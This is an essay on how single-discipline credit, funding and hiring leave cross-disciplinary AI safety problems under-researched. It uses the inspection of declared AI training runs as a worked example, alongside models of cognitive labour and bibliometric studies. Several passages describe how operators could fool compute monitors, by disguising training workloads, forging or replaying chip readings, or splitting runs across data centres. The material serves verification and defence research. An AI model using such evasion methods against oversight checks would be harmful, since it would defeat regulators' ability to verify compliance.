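# Why publication venues, funding and hiring leave cross-disciplinary AI safety problems without researchers

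## The fields, venues and funders involved in AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own faults, misuse or attacks on them. Its researchers come mainly from machine learning, computer security, and policy or law. These disciplines have their own conferences and journals, their own funders, and their own ideas of what finished research looks like. Some safety problems require two or three of these disciplines at once. If publication, funding and hiring all reward work inside a single discipline, these problems may attract few researchers, even when they are important.

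### Three research communities

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A typical project trains a language model in a new way and measures whether it becomes more honest, or studies a model's internal computations to explain why it gave a certain answer. Formal papers mostly go to the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Much of the work appears first, or only, as preprints or on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and criticise arguments without formal review. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for much of this research by employing the people who do it. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also fund it. A good result is usually experimental, either a method that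 beats earlier methods on a test other people can run or a demonstration of model behaviour that nobody had shown before. Conceptual arguments count too, though more on the forum than at the conferences.

AI security is research on protecting AI systems, and what they connect to, against attackers. Its main outlets are four security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Its funders include companies, science agencies, and defence agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder. Security researchers judge a result against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and do. A good paper presents an attack that works under a realistic threat model, or a defence that survives an attacker who knows how it works. A 98% success rate might satisfy a machine learning reviewer, but a security reviewer will ask about the other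 2%, because attackers will look for those cases.

AI policy and law covers the rules that governments and companies might adopt for AI, and how anyone would enforce them. Legal scholars publish in law reviews, political scientists publish in policy journals, and much of the rest appears as reports from think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). These reports can reach readers before any formal review. For example, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) released *Verifying International Agreements on AI* as a RAND working paper and invited comments. Universities, philanthropies and governments fund the work. A good result is a legal analysis that other lawyers accept, or a recommendation that an official could act on.

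The bibliography of *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) illustrates the separation. It lists about twenty works on what a chip's power draw and other physical traces reveal, and on how to use such traces. The papers on attacks, such as recovering a neural network's structure from magnetic emissions, appeared mostly at security conferences. The works on using hardware to enforce rules on AI were think-tank reports, preprints and ICML workshop papers. Two authors compiled this list for their own purposes, so it is weak evidence.

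Some researchers do work across these fields, and part of that work is called technical AI governance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define it in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. They published the paper in a machine learning journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### Credit, grants and problems that span fields

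A venue is a conference, journal or workshop that selects and publishes research. Large conferences often have several tracks, each with its own call for papers, criteria and reviewers, so two papers at the same conference can face different standards. Researchers care about venues partly because publication brings credit, meaning recognition that counts towards jobs, promotion and grants. Useful work may earn little credit. For example, a computer science hiring committee may give a candidate little credit for writing a report that a ministry relies on every week.

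Funders similarly divide their funding into grant categories, which are programmes or calls with their own scope, eligibility rules and reviewers. An applicant normally has to pick one.

A cross-disciplinary problem is one whose solution needs methods from at least two of these fields: technical alignment, computer security, and policy or law. A coordinator can divide some of these problems among specialists who never meet, by specifying in advance what each part must deliver and then assembling the results. Others need joint work, because the right specification for one part depends on what the specialists on another part find out.

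Rewards for single-discipline work do little damage when a problem can be divided among specialists, because each can publish in a venue in their own field and get the usual credit, though somebody still has to divide the problem and assemble the results. If the work has to be done jointly, those same rewards could leave it undone.

### An example: checking a declared training run

Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train an AI model above a certain size without safety tests. The operator of a data centre declares one training run, specifying the model, the code, the data, the chips and how long they will be used. An inspector has to check that the data centre ran that training run and no other.

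Existing law already depends on knowing how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. Yet *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) found no method for verifying even whether somebody is training a large model.

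The inspector's case is mostly bookkeeping. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the term "compute accounting" for it. A data centre with $N$ chips has $NT$ chip-hours available over a period of $T$ hours. If the inspector can confirm how the operator spent $V$ of them, the remainder is unexplained. The operator is in the clear if that remainder is smaller than $R$, the least that a forbidden run would need:

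$$NT - V < R$$

In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An inspector accounts for 6.5 million of them, and a forbidden training run needs at least 2 million. The remaining 0.7 million are too few for that run, but the same gap over three months leaves 2.1 million, which is enough. Three such data centres could also reach that total in one month by sharing a run. Scher and Thiergart count advances in this kind of distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

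To fill in $V$, the inspector needs knowledge of machine learning to recognise what the chips are doing. Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, runs a forward pass that produces an output. Training also runs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. So for the same amount of text, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference, and the difference is visible from outside the program.

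Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA chips report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They then spent five rounds trying to fool it by disguising training as other work. The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on types of disguise absent from its training data. Its detection rate was between 43% and 87% against disguises that exploited knowledge of its internals.

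A classifier of this sort can't tell the declared training run from a different one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats workload classification and detailed workload verification as separate tasks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early design for the second, harder task. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The operator keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The operator and inspector then check that retraining from the transcript would produce the snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would.

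All of this assumes that the readings are genuine, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their 98.2% depends on it. An operator who controls the software that reads the chip can send the inspector invented numbers, or replay old ones from a permitted job. Besides their classifier, they say, a working system would need a way of reading the chip that the operator can't tamper with, a signed channel from the chip to the inspector, and protection for the monitoring software. They present their work as moving the question from machine learning to hardware security.

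Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's power use directly instead of relying on the chip's own reporting. They clamped a probe onto the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Using 930 of these recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier hardened on the other three. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises and 48–88% of the time for the fourth, which an extra detection rule raised to 98% or more. Scher and Thiergart had judged in 2024 that classifying work from power consumption would likely be difficult against a state. The new result is encouraging, but it covers only one chip and four disguises, and a determined state has thousands of chips and could try other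 disguises.

Using a probe on a power cable requires someone in the building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site, and that the probe would need its own regulation. Policy negotiators have to settle whether inspectors may enter, what they may look at and how often they may return. Their decisions change the technical problem because, as Scher and Thiergart argue, physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

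Negotiators also have to decide what the inspection should establish. Training compute is only a rough measure of danger, and Shavit left open how to choose thresholds that achieve the policy's goal. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed writing effective technical rules as an unsolved problem. Even the classifier's sensitivity is partly a policy choice. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would rather not accuse its customers.

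The check fails if any one of these contributions is missing. Even a very good classifier detects nothing if it is given forged readings, and tamper-proof readings are of little use if nobody can interpret them. If both problems are solved but the threshold is badly chosen, the inspector can certify full compliance with a rule that doesn't reduce the danger.

Baker and colleagues put a related point more formally. They split verification into four claims, roughly: the operator produced its models and outputs as declared, the declared work has the required properties, known data centres have no unexplained use, and no secret data centres exist. (The example here leaves out the last.) A violator will go for whichever claim is easiest to fake. So if $p_i$ is the chance of detecting a violation of claim $i$, the chance for the whole regime is about

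$$p = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$$

and further work on anything but the weakest claim adds nothing. They note an exception for a violator who spreads small violations over several claims.

### Does the example divide?

The problem can partly be broken into narrow technical challenges, as Shavit set out to do. Rahman and Tajdari show that this approach can work. They finished and published a classifier without solving the hardware problem, by writing down what they needed from the hardware and assuming the hardware would provide it.

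The specifications depend on each other. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine slow readings from inside the chip. If security researchers conclude that no such reading is safe from forgery, the inspector may have to rely on one fast signal from outside the chip. That would require a different classifier, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, which uses thirty features of the current, mostly about its frequencies. Inspectors can use the outside probe only if an agreement lets them in. If negotiators lower the size threshold, previously tolerable errors become unacceptable, because a forbidden run can now be small enough to fall within the margin of error.

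A specialist can publish each component alone, but the overall design mostly can't be divided this way. Any incentive problem should therefore show up more in the work of choosing a rule, a sensor and a classifier that fit together than in the components. Recognising workloads is machine learning but not technical alignment, because it doesn't concern the goals a model pursues. The example still counts as cross-disciplinary because it needs both security and policy.

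### The class of problems it belongs to

Reuel and Bucknall arrange the open problems of technical AI governance in a grid. The columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The rows are six capacities that governance needs: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning goals into workable rules) and ecosystem monitoring. The data-centre check falls in three cells of the compute column, with classifying workloads under assessment, verifying them under verification, and anti-tamper hardware under security. The paper also lists the professional backgrounds that suit each problem, which helps specialists find a cell to work in, but a solution to one cell won't necessarily work with the solutions to neighbouring cells.

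Other parts of the grid also mix technical and political questions. In his talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) gave the example of watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable signal in AI-generated content. Policymakers promoted it while its technical prospects were uncertain. He proposed that policymakers set goals, technical experts work out what is feasible, and each side keep informing the other.

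Reuel, Soder and colleagues found the same pattern in EU, US and Chinese policy documents, which relied on tools for bias mitigation, privacy, model evaluation and content detection that were immature or missing. They also looked at who might supply these tools, and report that in the US in 2017, before the government AI institutes existed, less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% went into the private sector. They warn machine learning researchers that governance work may bring lower pay and slower progress towards tenure. They cite statistics for the pay gap but no evidence for the effect on tenure, which bears most directly on academic credit.

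## How expected credit steers the choice of research problem

The claim that incentives keep researchers away from cross-disciplinary problems rests on four premises:

1. Researchers choose problems partly by expected credit, which is the credit a project would bring, weighted by the chance of obtaining it.
2. Credit comes from bodies that belong to a single discipline, such as conferences, grant panels and university departments.
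3. Those bodies undervalue work that spans disciplines.
4. No other reward makes up the difference.

If all four are true, cross-disciplinary problems get fewer researchers than their importance warrants.

Premise 1 is hard to deny because of the word "partly". A researcher who cares mostly about preventing harm may still pick the project that a hiring committee will recognise when two projects look equally useful. Premise 2 fits universities well. An academic writing in R&D World cites the names of departments and journals, and how institutions allocate pay and grant money, as signs that science rewards deep specialisation. Premise 2 fits AI companies less well, since a company can promote someone for work that no conference would accept.

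Premise 3 is an empirical claim about how reviewers score mixed papers, how funders treat mixed applications and whom employers hire. Theory can't settle it but can show how large the undervaluation must be to matter. Premise 4 is the most vulnerable of the four, because one rich funder, or enough people who don't care about credit, could make it false.

### Campbell's fish scales

In a 1969 essay on the "ethnocentrism of disciplines", the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that each discipline ranks its topics, and that scholars who want a successful career work on the ones that rank highly (recounted in Jacobs, 2021, *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*). Effort therefore drifts towards the centre of each field, in his account, and topics at the edges are neglected.

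Campbell illustrated this with two diagrams. One shows the situation as he saw it, with specialties bunched into tight clusters and empty space between the clusters. The other shows his ideal, which he named the fish-scale model of omniscience. In it, specialties are as narrow as before, but they overlap evenly, like scales on a fish, and leave no gaps. Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, stresses that Campbell wanted focused specialisms that cross disciplinary boundaries. In AI safety, a person who spent a career on tamper-proof measurement of AI chips would have such a specialism, spanning machine learning and computer security.

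Jacobs doubts Campbell's picture of neglected gaps between disciplines. Campbell never listed the topics he thought scholars were neglecting, and right after drawing his diagram he conceded that the gaps might get some attention, but from people in different fields who ignored one another's work. Jacobs also asks why ambitious scholars would avoid neglected topics when working on them would build their reputations. Funding can attract scholars to such topics too. Raymond Mack, a contributor to the same 1969 collection, observed that sociologists moved into medical sociology and the study of poverty once money became available. And Campbell himself described disciplines as a "hodgepodge" of loosely connected areas, which is hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards a single centre.

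Jacobs's test case is education, which psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists all study, so any problem there would be overlap rather than a lack of researchers. The commentary *Re-appraising disciplines* makes a related argument from citation practices, which show knowledge passing between disciplines that critics describe as sealed silos.

This is good evidence that people do study the topics between fields, but weaker evidence about whether they work on them jointly. Economists and psychologists can each study schools by their own methods, whereas the parts of the data-centre inspection have to fit together. Citing a paper from another field also takes far less effort than spending a year on a project with the people who wrote it. The hedged version of Campbell's claim best fits cross-disciplinary AI safety problems: several fields attend to a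 topic, but their separate contributions don't add up to a solution.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether researchers move into a gap depends on what they get for doing so. A simple way to compare two projects is by credit per month of work:

$$c = \frac{a \times w \times s}{m}$$

Here $a$ is the chance that a venue accepts the paper, $w$ is the weight that employers give to an accepted paper of that kind, $s$ is the author's share of the credit, and $m$ is the number of months the work takes.

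Suppose a machine learning researcher can write either a paper in her own field with one colleague or a cross-disciplinary paper with four colleagues from security and law. The numbers here are invented.

| | Acceptance chance | Weight | Author's share | Months | Credit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-field paper | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.0208 |
| Mixed paper | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.0008 |

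The single-field paper brings 25 times as much credit per month because four smaller differences multiply. The acceptance chance and the author's share each differ by a factor of 2.5, and the weight and the time each differ by a factor of 2.

If reviewers accepted both papers at the same rate, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. If employers also gave both papers the same weight, it would still be 5 to 1, because the mixed paper has more authors and takes longer.

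That last factor of 5 arises because joint work takes time and divides the credit, not because anyone undervalues it. So cross-disciplinary work could still be a poor choice for a researcher even if premise 3 is false. On these numbers, fixing only reviewing would remove less than half of the disadvantage, measured in multiples.

How committees divide credit among authors therefore matters a good deal. The economics paper *Credit History* presents a formal model in which the allocation of credit affects whether scientists collaborate at all. The example also makes a rather harsh assumption, that credit is split equally among authors. If committees gave every author full credit, the ratio would fall from 25 to 1 to 10 to 1, and with fair reviewers and employers it would be only 2 to 1.

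The formula leaves out several things, some of which favour the mixed paper. One is that authors can resubmit after a rejection. Suppose they resubmit until a venue accepts the paper, each rejection adds one month of work, and the odds stay the same each time. A paper with a 25% chance is then rejected three times on average, and a paper with a 10% chance nine times. The comparison becomes $1 \times 0.5 \div 9$ against $0.5 \times 0.2 \div 21$, or a little under 12 to 1. Resubmission halves the gap, but the mixed project then takes 21 months of work plus waiting time, and a doctoral student may not have that long.

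Opening a new area can bring far more credit than an ordinary paper. If one accepted mixed paper in ten founds a new line of research, that paper would have to earn about 240 times the credit of an ordinary mixed paper to cancel a disadvantage of 25 to 1, or about 40 times to cancel 5 to 1. This is possible, since founding papers sometimes get hundreds of times the usual number of citations. But with a 10% acceptance chance, only one submission in a hundred would be such a paper. A tenured professor can plan around those odds, but somebody who needs a job in two years can't.

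The formula also leaves out the effort of learning to work with another field, which falls with each project. And it gives a paper the same credit no matter how many other people are working on the problem. Letting credit depend on that number changes the results a great deal.

### Why credit can draw researchers towards neglected work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community of scientists should divide itself among rival approaches, and whether selfish motives help or hinder this. He imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography (method I) or guess at structures by building toy models (method II). They all agree that an individual chemist is more likely to find the structure with method I.

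There are $N$ chemists, of whom $n$ use method I and $N-n$ use method II. Write $P_i(n)$ for the chance that method $i$ delivers the answer when $n$ people use it. This chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling $p_i$, which represents how promising the method is in itself. In Kitcher's simplest case,

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $k$ measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods never both succeed. The community's chance of an answer is then $P_1(n) + P_2(N-n)$. It is highest at the point where one more chemist would add equally to either method:

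$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Chemists who each choose the method more likely to reach the truth all choose method I, so they never find this molecule if only method II can find it.

Kitcher then imagines chemists who want only to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the winner, so a chemist using method I has a chance of $P_1(n)/n$. She gains by switching to method II if

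$$\frac{P_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{P_1(n)}{n}$$

People keep switching until nobody can gain by it. When $k$ is large and method II is not too unpromising, that happens close to

$$n^* = \frac{p_1 N}{p_1 + p_2}$$

In an invented example with 30 chemists, $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.5$, the community has a 60% chance of success if all 30 use method I, and each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize. The first to switch to method II would have a 12% chance of the prize, because she would have no rivals there. Others follow until 20 use method I and 10 use method II, which raises the community's chance of success to 89.8%. The best possible division, 16 and 14, would give 90.0%. Self-interest therefore brings the chemists close to the optimum, while the pure truth-seekers all stay on method I and have a 60% chance of success.

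The model can also be used to define "fewer researchers than their importance warrants". The shortage is the number of researchers who would give the community its best chance of success, minus the number working on the project.

Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how a scientist who wants credit has to consider both whether a project will succeed and whether she will be the first to complete it. The first consideration draws her towards the most promising project, and the second towards one with fewer people working on it.

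The second consideration matters in science because of the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to those close behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes to society's benefit. He argues that it suits cases where any success after the first adds little. For example, chemists learn nothing new when a second team finds the same molecular structure.

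Some AI safety work doesn't fit that condition. If a second team tried and failed to fool a workload classifier, the result would be valuable, because a regulator would have to rely on the classifier against governments that also want to fool it. Credit can leave useful work like this undone even within a single discipline. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the reward system assumes that findings replicate, and that the priority rule systematically discourages researchers from checking whether they do.

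### How large the undervaluation has to be

Kitcher's result is a serious objection to premise 4. If cross-disciplinary problems are neglected, a researcher who takes one up has few rivals and so a better chance of getting the credit. But Kitcher's chemists compete for the same prize whichever method they use, whereas premise 3 is in effect that the prize is smaller for some kinds of work.

The model can include this by keeping the same 30 chemists but giving a success with method II only a fraction of the credit that a success with method I brings. The table shows the point at which the chemists stop switching.

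| Credit for method II, relative to method I | Chemists on method II | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 89.8% |
| One half | 5 | 87.5% |
| One fifth | 1 | 71.8% |
| One tenth or less | 0 | 60.0% |

Halving the credit for method II halves the number of people working on it, but this hardly hurts the community, because the first few people to join a method contribute the most. Larger discounts do more damage. Once the credit falls below about a sixth of its full value, the lack of rivals no longer makes up for the loss, and nobody switches to method II.

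So the conclusion of the four-premise argument follows only if the evaluation penalty, the lower score or chance of success that work receives because it spans fields, is large. On the invented numbers above, a ratio of 25 to 1 or 10 to 1 would leave nobody on the neglected project, and 5 to 1 would leave one person. The two calculations match only roughly, because the ratio of credit per month includes the chance of acceptance and the length of the work, whereas Kitcher's model has its own chance of success and doesn't count months. Kitcher's methods are also competing ways to solve one problem, but two separate safety problems may both need solving, in which case success on the popular one doesn't make up for failure on the other.

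### Problems that need several people at once

The table assumes that the first person to join a project accomplishes more than any later one. Kitcher thought this might be unrealistic, and considered a second case in which progress is slow until a critical mass of workers has gathered:

$$P_i(n) = \frac{p_i}{k^2N^2}\left(3n^2 - \frac{2n^3}{kN}\right) \quad \text{for } n < kN$$

Above $kN$ workers, the method is at its ceiling and $P_i(n) = p_i$. This is closer to a joint project, where a machine learning researcher can't do the security or legal part on her own.

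The same 30 chemists, with the same ceilings, can get stuck on method I if a method needs nine people to reach its full promise. With everyone on method I, each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize, as before. One who left alone for method II would have a chance of about 1%, and two who left together would have 1.9% each, so neither move is worthwhile. Three who left together would have 2.6% each, and others would then gain by following them until the community reached 20 and 10 again. That good division is stable, but no chemist has a reason to be the first to leave method I. Kitcher notes that large communities are especially likely to get stuck like this.

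His remedy is what he calls local autocracy. If a laboratory director can decide that the whole group will change methods, enough people adopt the new method at once to make it worthwhile. This works less well across disciplines, because the alignment researcher, the security researcher and the lawyer who would have to move together usually work in different departments, and no director has authority over all three.

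Undervaluing a method does far more harm here than in the smooth case. With a critical mass of nine, a member of a group on method II has at best a 3.75% chance of the prize. If credit for method II is worth half as much, that chance is worth less than a 1.9% chance at full credit. Everyone has a 2% chance by staying put, so no group of any size gains by moving. The same discount that barely lowered the community's chance of success in the smooth case now leaves method II with nobody and the community's chance at 60%.

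These models make further assumptions that favour the neglected project. They assume that researchers know how promising each project is and how many others are working on it, and as Weisberg points out, the list of projects is fixed from the start. In a gap between disciplines, a newcomer may not know that a problem exists, or may be unable to judge whether anyone can solve it. Weisberg imagines a psychologist at the start of her career in a new area, who sensibly begins by replicating an earlier finding or choosing a very similar project. Between fields, there may be no earlier finding to replicate. Kitcher's chemists can also change methods freely, though he observes that the difficulty of retraining may get in the way between fields.

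Credit therefore draws researchers to neglected problems when one or two people can make progress alone, they can see that the problem is open, they already have most of the skills, and success brings about as much credit as it would elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari's workload classifier meets most of these conditions, while designing a whole inspection regime meets almost none.

### Researchers who choose by mission

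A different objection to Premise 1 is that many people work on AI safety because they fear what AI might do, and would take a less prestigious project if they thought it reduced the danger more. Credit may hardly affect their choice of problem.

Even a researcher with no interest in prestige often needs credit to reach other goals. A doctoral student who wants to spend the next thirty years on AI safety has to persuade someone to hire her, and that person may judge candidates by how many papers they have published. She might reasonably choose a single-field problem now so that she can work on something more useful later. Premise 1 predicts this choice, even though she is motivated by the mission. The objection is stronger for researchers with secure posts and for those whose employers judge work by its usefulness.

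A shared mission can also leave problems neglected. Kitcher's high-minded, truth-seeking chemists all choose method I. Safety researchers would likewise all work on the same problem if they agreed that it mattered most and each chose it for that reason. To avoid this, they have to consider how much they would add given what everyone else is working on. Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational if they are willing to pursue a theory they consider inferior because the community needs someone to pursue it. In AI safety, such a person might think the study of models' internal computations matters most but work on data-centre inspections because hardly anyone else does. The standard is demanding, and Kitcher admits that it is an even more bloodless ideal than the usual philosophical picture of the rational scientist.

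In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, Zollman (2018) used an economic model to compare scientists who want only truth, only credit, or both. He concluded that those who want both should count as the most rational in many but not all situations.

A few mission-driven people might be enough to get a neglected problem started. In the critical-mass example, if three chemists moved for their own reasons, it would be worthwhile for a fourth to follow, because moving would give that chemist a 3.1% chance of the prize, compared with 2.2% for staying. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found something similar in a different kind of model, where scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches that they can't fully see in advance. Mavericks, who avoid approaches others have taken, led followers to produce more,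 and mixed populations of the two were ideal in many research domains.

In the critical-mass example, however, followers join only if the credit is available when they arrive. With half credit, no one joins the three pioneers, however committed they are, and the problem needs nine researchers. The mission objection defeats the four-premise argument only where enough mission-driven researchers can do without credit, take account of what others are neglecting, and together have the skills the problem needs.

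Premise 4 can also fail if somebody pays for the work directly. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as an invisible hand, shape how scientists distribute themselves. A funder or institute that hired an alignment researcher, a security researcher and a lawyer together would be doing what Kitcher's laboratory director does, and a long enough contract could compensate them for the credit they gave up. This would help only with problems the funder had noticed and chosen to support.

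## Which cross-disciplinary problems lack authors, and what else could explain it

The four-premise argument explains why cross-disciplinary problems would have too few researchers, but it doesn't establish that they do. Counting papers and co-authors can give an estimate of how many people work on a problem, but nobody has a good estimate of how many it needs. The counts can still show whether researchers from different fields work together and which topics they don't study.

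### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They associate safety with robustness, alignment and long-term risk, and ethics with fairness, accountability and present harms. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

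They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author based on their papers. They then linked every pair of coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% were between two authors in the same community, either safety or ethics.

That figure needs a baseline, because many links would stay inside a community even if researchers ignored the boundary. Suppose safety researchers account for a share $a$ of all the link ends, and ethics researchers for the other $1-a$. Random pairing then puts both ends in the same community with probability

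$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

This is 50% if the communities are equal in size but 68% if they are split 80/20, which would make 83.1% much less striking.

The actual split can be calculated from two other figures in the study. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and of those that involve an ethics researcher, 68.2% stay within ethics. Safety therefore has about 55% of the link ends, which gives a baseline of about 51%, far below the observed 83.1%.

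Part of the excess comes from the method, though. An author's label depends on their papers, including the shared paper that links them to a co-author. Suppose every author has three papers, each paper is about safety or ethics with equal probability, and the majority decides the label. Two people who share one paper would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, even if they chose collaborators without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the links at random. Neither check corrects for this built-in similarity, because both remove it from the randomized networks used for comparison.

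The two communities also overlap more than the headline suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages fit together only if the calculation has two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned these mixed authors to one side or left them out. (A keyword match is weak evidence of spanning two fields, since "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list.)

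According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the underlying calculation ranks authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific co-authors connect the network however one divides it, so their importance is poor evidence of a divide between safety and ethics in particular.

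The distances between authors are similarly ambiguous. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% in shuffled networks. But the share is slightly lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers.

The study supports the idea that researchers tend to collaborate within their own community, but the boundary it measures, between safety and ethics, is not the one that matters most for cross-disciplinary problems. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers about traditional cybersecurity threats, and their sample includes none of the four main security conferences. Their ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so policy papers at the sampled conferences count as ethics, and they didn't collect law reviews or think-tank reports. Safety and ethics researchers may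 also stay apart because some on the ethics side think that attention to existential risk takes money and talent away from present harms. That reason may not apply to other pairs of fields, such as alignment and security, where researchers can fail to collaborate without any disagreement.

### Topics with few papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted topics instead of collaborations. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with help from a language model.

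They also searched titles and abstracts for terms from eight areas where deployed AI can do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted 67 corporate papers in these areas (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 academic papers (6% of the universities').

Copyright comes closest to a cross-disciplinary problem in the sense used here, because it needs both lawyers and people who understand how models use their training data. Strauss and colleagues found about five papers on it, which probably undercounts the legal work. They selected papers by terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "foundation model", so they could have missed an article on copyright and "generative AI". Their listed copyright terms include "copyright law" and "copyrighted material" but not "copyright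 infringement". The study also has no independent estimate of the right share for judging whether 4% is too small.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mostly peer-reviewed work on AI safety. They found 2,666 papers in two databases and another 117 by following references from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. They sorted these by eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails because its data is corrupted or unusual. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the problem of building a system that accepts correction.

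They also mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks and defences. Security topics are evidently an established part of the safety literature, but we can't tell from this how often security researchers write the papers, or whether they have co-authors from other fields.

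The review is poorly suited to finding neglected problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote it to show that AI safety is much broader than concern about existential risk. They excluded most preprints, all the forum posts where a good deal of alignment research appears, and papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow domain. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the work on inspecting data centres existed.

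### Neglect inside computer security

Researchers can neglect work that lies entirely inside their own field. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited in 16 literature reviews on AI security and privacy topics into attacks and defences. The count was 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. AI venues were close to even, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

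The overall ratio of attacks to defences cited depends heavily on which 16 papers one picks. With duplicates included, it is about 1.4 to 1. Dropping a single paper on black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, lowers it to 1.1. Dropping the paper on certified robustness instead, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defences, raises it to 1.9. But most of the 16 papers cite more attacks than defences, as do most surveys in a separate sample, where the ratio averages 2.15.

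Zhang attributes the gap to what each kind of paper has to prove. An attack paper has to show that one system fails under some conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method works against attackers who adapt, across many models, without making those models slow or inaccurate. The gap widened as the field grew, which makes it hard to explain as a temporary phase. Zhang considers that explanation, in which a young field needs attacks first because nobody can defend against threats they don't understand.

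Zhang infers the difference in rewards from paper counts and from complaints about evaluation in the literature, without comparing acceptance rates. Even so, attack and defence researchers share a discipline and submit to the same conferences, so the difficulty of crossing fields can't explain why defence research lags. The same handicap could affect the data-centre problem, because an inspection system is a defence against an operator who wants to cheat. A security researcher who works on it faces the heavier burden of proof before a lawyer or a machine learning researcher joins the project.

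### Who has worked on data-centre inspections

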